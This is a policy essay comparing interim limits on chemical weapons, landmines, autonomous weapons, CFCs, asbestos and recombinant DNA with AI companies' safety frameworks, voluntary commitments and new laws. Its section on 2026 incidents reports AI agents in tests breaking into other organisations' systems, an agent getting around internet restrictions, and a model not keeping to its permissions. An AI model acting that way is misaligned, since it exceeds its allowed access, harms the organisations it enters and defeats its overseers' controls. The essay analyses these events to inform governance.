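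Eight states declared a total of 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents. The convention gave them at most fifteen years, until April 2012, to destroy these stocks, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Destruction was therefore completed 98 years after the ban on use, and it covered only what governments had declared.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Its forces went on using chemical weapons. International investigators blamed them for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and for a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Syria had either hidden or rebuilt part of its sarin program. Chlorine reveals a different weakness in the convention, since no treaty is going to eliminate a chemical that factories and waterworks need.

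The Geneva Protocol probably did little to prolong the 68-year wait for the elimination of chemical weapons. It could have delayed elimination only if governments would otherwise have accepted it sooner. The disarmament conference of the 1930s discussed a ban on preparing for chemical warfare, but the conference collapsed after Germany walked out. During most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused the inspections that a ban would have needed, as it did with nuclear tests. The protocol may have helped, since negotiators in the 1980s did not have to argue over whether using gas was wrong.

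### Landmines: restrictions, then a ban made elsewhere

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it, even decades after a war has ended. In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, tightened their rules on mines. Every anti-personnel mine had to contain enough metal for a detector to find it. Outside fenced and guarded minefields, armies could use only mines that destroyed themselves. At least 90% had to do so within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Governments could put off the main changes for up to nine years.

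These were risk-reduction measures, since an army that followed them could lay as many mines as before. Campaigners and many governments thought they were far too weak. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a total ban to return to Ottawa and sign one in December 1997. The negotiators met outside the consensus forum, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined the talks late and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, then withdrew when the others refused. Governments began signing the ban on December 3, 1997, 19 months after the agreement on restrictions, and 122 signed within two days.

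The restrictions did little to reduce support for a ban, perhaps because people knew the weaker measure would achieve little, as in the last of the nudge experiments. Doctors, deminers and survivors were already telling the public that self-destructing mines would not solve the problem.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research arm, counted about 25 casualties a day in 1999, nine in 2013 and about 17 in 2024. The count includes casualties from homemade mines and unexploded shells and misses many victims, so it only roughly measures the treaty's effect. Clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the early decline.

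Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States never joined the ban, but all five are bound by the 1996 restrictions, so the weaker rules still have a use. Russia has nonetheless laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The consensus forum has not gone much further on its own. After the forum's 2021 review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that members had again failed to agree on action against mines other than anti-personnel mines.

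The ban has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. All five border Russia, and they said they might need mines to defend that border. The treaty requires only six months' notice of withdrawal, but a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine, which could not withdraw for that reason, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

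Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member, as do more than 150 other states. But the states that left did so when mines became most useful to them, which is when a limit matters most. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines and now have to buy or make new ones. The treaty could not stop them from leaving, but it made rearming slower and more expensive.

### Autonomous weapons: two more years

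The forum that produced the 1996 restrictions has been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews. In 2019 the forum's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

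The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The members' review conference in Geneva, which opened on November 16, had to decide whether even to start negotiating one. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) welcomed these elements but said a binding instrument would need several more. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that in September American and Russian delegates removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

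Governments came to Geneva with very different aims. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports several of the positions in the table, and RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, adds those of China and some others.

| Governments | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a treaty, if possible within a year |
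| China, Iran and Ukraine | In favor of a new protocol, or willing to support one |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result is binding |
| United States | Spend five years on non-binding guidelines |
| Russia and Israel | No binding rules, because existing law is enough |

The position of France and Germany is less clear than it appears in the table. Both had joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under that plan, experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol the same year. RBC-Ukraine nevertheless lists both countries among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have wanted a firm timetable but not a binding agreement. China's support may also be weaker than it looks, since in earlier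 talks it defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would have covered few of them.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately wasting time, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

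Early on November 21 the conference gave the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, after which they will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The chair had originally proposed spending two years negotiating a binding protocol. The conference president told reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

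The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. Max Tegmark, founder of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

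The new mandate is better than an open-ended one because it gives the experts a deadline for answering the question of legal force. But the states that refused a binding treaty in 2026 can refuse again in 2028. The case for optimism depends on those states changing their minds within two years, and the mandate gives them no reason to do so.

A consensus forum can still produce a ban. In 1995 the same convention prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But few governments expected to need blinding lasers, while several armies now consider autonomy essential.

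The landmine campaigners went elsewhere, and enough states support an instrument on autonomous weapons for its backers to do the same. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one, according to Anews. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counts 130 states in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Support at the conference itself was narrower, at nearly 100 states. The General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote, so no single state could block them.

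Campaigners have claimed since 2023 that long mandates in Geneva are meant to keep the work out of the General Assembly (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*). They can't prove the motive, but an opponent of binding rules would have good reason to prefer two more years of talks to a vote it would lose. If the Geneva process does keep the work out of the Assembly, it is an obstacle to binding rules, even if everything it produces is useful.

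A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted by vote would probably not include the United States or Russia. The landmine ban suggests that it could still be worth having, because most states would follow it and the others might face some stigma. But most of the harm from mines came from cheap weapons held by many armies, while the most advanced autonomous weapons will belong to a few states, most of which oppose a treaty. The absence of those states would therefore matter more than the absence of some states from the landmine ban.

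Activists say that drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times, but experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. If the experts are right, a ban adopted now would require few armies to give anything up, but a ban adopted in 2028 may require more of them to do so.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals: a framework that led to a phase-out

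Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans and cleaned electronic circuits. They are harmless to breathe and do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

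The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In the international talks that followed, it wanted other countries to do the same, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity that would have left its companies room to grow. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 required only research and cooperation. But the governments also passed a resolution to keep negotiating a protocol, aiming to adopt it in 1987.

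They kept to that date. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. This limit was binding, but it would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the air, because they stay there for decades. Suppose emissions add 6% a year to the amount in the air and sunlight removes 1%, so the amount grows by 5% a year. Halving emissions still leaves growth of 2%, and only a cut of about five-sixths stops it. American officials estimated at the time that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stabilize the concentration.

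The protocol included procedures for tightening its limits. Scientists had to reassess the evidence at least every four years, and members could speed up the cuts by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. These faster cuts bound every member without a new ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund.

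Weak first steps rarely lead to results as good as the protocol's. By 2022 the world had phased out almost 99% of the chemicals that the protocol controls. The UN's scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

New evidence was part of the cause. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna Convention, and by 1988 measurements had firmly linked it to chlorine. But substitutes probably mattered as much. Spray cans could already use other gases. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for alternatives for refrigeration in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed in 1986 as the negotiations became serious, and the main replacement reached the market in the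 early 1990s.

Substitutes therefore made the phase-out easier, but companies developed them because they expected a limit. A government that had waited in 1985 for a good replacement might have waited much longer. DuPont also had less to lose than it first appeared, because it could sell the replacements. It preferred rules that also bound its European rivals over rules that applied only in the United States.

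Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well, using the institutions and procedures they already had.

### Asbestos: controlled use for most of a century

Asbestos is a cheap mineral fiber that resists fire. Inhaled fibers cause lung scarring (asbestosis), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that is nearly always fatal. In 1930 a British government study found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. The next year Britain required factories to control the dust.

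Britain's first asbestos regulations, in 1931, began what the industry later called controlled use, the idea that asbestos is safe enough if employers keep exposure low. Britain tightened the rules several times before banning the last common type in 1999. The original rules covered only certain factory work, leaving out the builders, shipyard workers and insulation workers who handled the finished products. A standard from the late 1960s aimed to limit asbestosis but made no allowance for cancer.

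The US workplace safety agency's own estimates show how much risk remains under strict control. At two fibers per cubic centimeter of air, it estimated that asbestos would kill 64 of every 1,000 workers exposed throughout a 45-year career. At 0.1 fibers, the American limit since 1994, it estimated 3.4 in 1,000. That is far lower, but a death rate of about one in 300 is still high when another material would do the job. The lower figure also depends on employers keeping to the limit, and a carpenter who drills into an old ceiling may not know it contains asbestos.

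Mesothelioma killed 153 people in Britain in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. The disease usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos, so a government can believe for decades that its policy is working. By the time the deaths revealed that the early rules were too weak, another generation of workers had been exposed. Most of those who died had breathed the fibers when controls were poor, so the figures do not show that the strictest modern controls fail. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work.

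Controlled use of asbestos also became an argument against banning it. In France, a committee of industry representatives, unions and officials promoted controlled use from 1982 until 1995. A French Senate inquiry later concluded that the industry had exploited scientific uncertainty through this committee. France announced a ban in 1996, and Canada, then a major exporter, challenged it at the World Trade Organization, arguing that controlled use would be enough. Canada lost in 2001 because controlled use could not achieve the level of protection France had chosen.

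The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but manufacturers challenged the ban and a federal court overturned most of it in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered weaker regulation. This is an unusually clear case of pre-emption, since the mere possibility of a weaker measure helped defeat the stronger one. The agency did not ban the last type in commercial use until 2024. American asbestos consumption still fell from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to under 1,000 by 2020. This was largely because companies feared lawsuits from victims, which affected consumption more than the lack of a ban did.

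The International Labour Organization adopted a convention in 1986 that banned the most dangerous type of asbestos and set safety rules for the rest. Twenty years later its annual conference called for an end to all use, and added that nobody should cite the convention to justify continued use, as people evidently had been doing. About 70 countries have now banned asbestos, but the world still mines more than a million tons a year, down from nearly five million in the late 1970s.

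### Recombinant DNA: a moratorium, then safety guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried about putting genes from a cancer-causing animal virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

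The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and continued to prohibit a few experiments.

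Estimates of the danger then fell. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. To test one of the original fears, government scientists inserted DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They found that the mice were far less likely to be infected this way than by the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. The first drug from the technology, human insulin, went on sale in 1982, and nobody has documented an epidemic from this research.

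The moratorium worked partly because it was short and had a clear purpose. The scientists had agreed to stop until they could assess the risk, and they lost little more than some months of work by waiting. In 1974 there was no industry that stood to lose money. The group was small, most of its members depended on a few public funders, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result.

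The guidelines may have kept Congress from passing a law. In 1977 it considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, after scientists argued that the guidelines were enough. Companies that took no NIH money could therefore choose whether to follow the guidelines. This gap probably did little harm, because the danger turned out to be small, but it might have been very dangerous if the early fears had been right.

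Luck explains some of the success. The people who judged the risk also wanted to do the experiments, and they happened to be right that it was low. They left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons program that would use the new methods, in breach of the 1972 convention, and a moratorium among scientists who published their work could not stop it.

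### Conditions that recur

The table counts from the first measure named to the later one. For autonomous weapons there is no later measure yet.

| Technology | First measure | Later measure | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Ban on use, 1925 | Elimination treaty, 1993 | 68 years | 72,304 tons destroyed by 2023; further use in Syria |
| Landmines | Restrictions, 1996 | Ban, 1997 | 19 months | Over 55 million mines destroyed; five members left in 2025 and 2026 |
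| Autonomous weapons | Principles, 2019 | None | 7 years so far | Legal force undecided until at least 2028 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Framework, 1985 | Cuts, 1987; phase-out, 1990 | 2.5 years; 5 years | Almost 99% phased out |
| Asbestos in Britain | Dust control, 1931 | Full ban, 1999 | 68 years | About 2,500 mesothelioma deaths a year in the 2010s |
| Recombinant DNA | Moratorium, 1974 | Safety guidelines, 1976 | 23 months | Rules relaxed from 1979 |

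Substitutes made several of these limits easier to accept, but having one was not enough to produce a ban. Builders could replace most asbestos long before many governments required them to, and mining countries still sell it because it is cheap. How well a military substitute works depends on the war, so one that is adequate in peacetime may not sustain a limit in a crisis. An army that fears invasion may decide that nothing delays infantry as cheaply as mines do. Remote-controlled drones can do much of what autonomous ones do until the enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is now routine in Ukraine.

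It also helps if outsiders can measure compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without an inspector having to enter a factory. Emissions fell soon after the reports appeared. Chemical weapons inspectors could weigh the stocks that governments declared but had much more trouble finding undeclared ones.

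Limits on autonomous weapons are even harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They have no comparable instrument for AI. Two drones with identical hardware might differ only in a line of software that requires a human to approve each strike, and a government could change that line after the inspectors left.

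Built-in review helped when the reviewers had the power to act. Under the Montreal Protocol, members could vote for faster cuts in response to new evidence, and the NIH could rewrite its guidelines within months. The convention that covers autonomous weapons also has regular reviews, but a single member can block any result. Similarly, a few countries have repeatedly blocked the listing of white asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals since 2006, although listing would only require exporters to get the importing government's informed consent. Review is equally useful for lifting restrictions. Without it, those on recombinant DNA might have lasted long after scientists stopped believing in the danger.

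Those who gained from delay had much more power in some of these cases than in others. Asbestos companies earned money every year that a ban did not come, while their workers fell ill only decades later. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were restricting their own work and gained nothing from delay. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it expected to sell the replacements. In Geneva, the states that want to develop autonomous weapons freely can veto the treaty that would restrict those weapons, and they can legally build them while talks continue.

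These conditions overlap too much for six cases to separate their effects. CFCs had substitutes, measurable emissions, a strong review process and a major producer that came to favor a ban, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Asbestos had substitutes, and inspectors could measure the fibers in the air, yet the ban took decades. If one condition matters most, it is probably who gains from delay, because those who gain can resist the search for substitutes, dispute the measurements and obstruct the reviews.

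## AI: how interim safety rules have performed

AI companies wrote the first safety rules for frontier models themselves, and they have more to lose from a pause than the biologists of 1974 did. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and twelve developers had one by the end of 2025. California and the EU now attach legal duties to these frameworks, so a weak framework can also weaken the law that relies on it.

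### How a safety framework works

Under a framework, the developer first names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then chooses a test result that would indicate this ability and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others, such as filters that block dangerous requests, make the model harder to misuse. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops training or holds back the release until they are.

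In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the tighter security and filters that its policy required for that level of risk. Because these safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to stop the release.

The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months. By the next test the model could be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable, so the threshold should be at most 35% of the dangerous level. If the safeguards take another four months to build, it should be at most 18%. Most dangerous abilities can't be measured on a scale that allows this calculation, so developers have to guess the margin.

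A framework is therefore a risk-reduction measure with a limit attached, which applies only if the safeguards fall behind.

### Whether a framework is a conditional pause

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that frameworks are a better kind of pause. (Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.) A call to stop now usually leaves open what would allow developers to start again, while a framework can set the conditions for both stopping and restarting in advance. Companies are also more willing to promise to stop at a danger they haven't reached yet, and governments can later turn the promise into law.

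Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made a similar case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain ability must have certain protections in place or else delay the model. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because it places little burden on developers if the danger never comes.

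But companies find it hard to keep promises that require nothing of them until later, because their preferences can change by then, a problem known as time inconsistency. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), by Siméon Campos of the French nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the thresholds were vague and that the policies did not specify how much risk the company would accept. Critics also worry that a developer that writes its own thresholds can decide that each new model falls just short of them, while politicians conclude that the company has the problem under control.

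*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could do much better by adopting practices that other companies already use.

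The frameworks were especially weak on the parts that a conditional pause depends on. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could check. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause. OpenAI's left final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add to the risk from competitors' models. If every company does this, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

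Campos helped write both the benchmark and the original criticism, and a young industry was likely to do badly when compared with aviation. The scores also measure companies' written frameworks, and a careful company could have a poor one. The written framework still matters a lot for Hubinger's argument, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a condition it never stated clearly. Outsiders have also done little to check what companies do in practice, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

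### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

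Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that its tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company probably couldn't achieve some of the safeguards for the most dangerous models, such as security against hackers working for a foreign government, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

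The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. Stelling and colleagues also quote a clause in the old policy under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was creating the same danger. The pledge was therefore weaker than it sounded, and the company withdrew it as models were becoming more capable. Anthropic did explain the change in public, which is better than leaving the promise in the policy and ignoring it.

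Companies also change their frameworks without clearly disclosing it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' frameworks and checked the changes against each company's own account of them. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The companies that published an account did not clearly identify 64% of all their material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. They left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

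Anthropic's February revision made 86 material changes. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. The company explained at length why it dropped its pause pledge, but did not mention 27 of the changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

These counts give trivial and important commitments equal weight. Companies also added 173 commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share of weakenings to just under half. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Zhu used Claude models for much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently. However, when two different models classified a sample, the results changed by only a few points. The evidence that commitments have generally weakened is therefore fairly good, but the exact percentages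 are less reliable.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the break-in. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

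Frameworks rely on tests to find dangers before they cause harm, but in these cases the tests themselves caused harm. Many of the usual safeguards, such as filters on customer requests, did not apply because the models were not serving customers. The low scores for loss-of-control safeguards were an earlier sign of roughly this gap.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. The table includes Anthropic's later delay for comparison.

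| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned run was also on hold | The July break-in | Two weeks; the large run until August 28 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic |
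| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions | No end date | OpenAI, once it is confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | More time for safety work | Until January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic |

The details in the first two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to a September 20 incident in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

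Companies mostly paused after something had gone wrong, not because a test result had crossed a published threshold. A framework came closest to working as designed on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical," the highest level in its framework. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, though no law required it to. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

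OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work without waiting for an agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest model of a race, in which a company keeps going no matter what its rivals do. But the pauses mostly set them back very little. If capability doubled every four months, even a complete stop of two weeks would leave a company only about 8% behind where it would otherwise have been. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers also faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it may have selfish reasons to stop for a while. It would have much less reason to stop for years over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

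The companies that paused also decided when it was safe to restart. OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause is that it is confident in the new safeguards. Outsiders can't tell in advance what would meet that condition, or whether OpenAI would relax it if a rival released a new model.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies, all but one of them in 2023, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the model weights and share information about risks. They said they would keep to these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so the commitments were explicitly an interim measure.

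Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies met an average of 53% of the items, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

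The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All sixteen published information about what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either, so they met those items without doing anything. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public safety information with the government.

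Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that, the average across all sixteen would be only 21%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some of their security secret, so the true scores are probably higher. The study also cannot show that the commitments caused the good behavior it found. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments better. This selection problem would make the commitments look more effective than they were.

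The study's clearest criticism is that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, at first repeated this mistake. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted questions about enforcement before the text was published. The former negotiator who objected in Homeland Security News Wire to the words "believe" and "should" found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. The accord uses the firm word "will" only at the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. He also pointed out that the accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons for pushing ahead.

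The accord has since become more specific. The government's AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 it met the companies and set dates for the accord's main goals. According to CNA, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By then it is also to announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

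Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. But deadlines are a real improvement on saying what companies "should" do, because in January people will be able to ask whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor. A company that hasn't will find this harder to explain than a failure to act on a belief it had stated.

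Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so the auditors may start work without anything definite to audit against. The board committees may meet before the standards are finished, or just after. Perhaps the auditors will help write the standards, which would be useful, but they would then be judging their own work.

The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding form of audit, in which outsiders assess a company's systems and practices against standards, check its safety claims, and have deep and secure access to non-public information. The December milestones require an auditor to "monitor model safety", which could mean this kind of audit or something far weaker, such as reading the company's own reports.

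### Laws that regulate development without limiting it

Several laws now bind frontier developers without capping how capable their models may become.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
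| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion under the EU law, 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market there, but this wouldn't stop the company from training the model elsewhere.

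California's law makes the voluntary promises in a company's own framework binding, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. For example, a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The threat of a fine may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

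Zhu found one change that may have given some of Anthropic's commitments more legal force. In February, the company moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy into the separate document it had written for California's law. But it has withdrawn three earlier versions of that document, so readers cannot check how the text has changed.

California already requires companies to justify material changes within thirty days, and the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires a changelog. A company can satisfy either rule by explaining in general terms why it rewrote a section, without listing every commitment that changed. Zhu proposes requiring that list. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before California's rule took effect and 67% afterward, but these figures cover only eight revisions and can't show whether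 the rule had any effect.

The laws also cover only some of what went wrong in 2026. Most of the incidents that companies must report to California involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so companies may not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Legislators wrote these definitions before the summer's events and could widen them.

Binding rules can be delayed too, because a legislature can change its mind much as a company can, although it has to do so in public. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties are different from the ones on frontier models.

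California had earlier come close to a conditional limit. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly, he said, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use. That reason counts against the argument that voluntary frameworks pre-empted the stronger bill by making it look unnecessary. Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. Without the frameworks California might have had no law at all, since SB 53 largely requires companies to publish and follow the kind of document that some of them had already written.

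### A channel between Washington and Beijing

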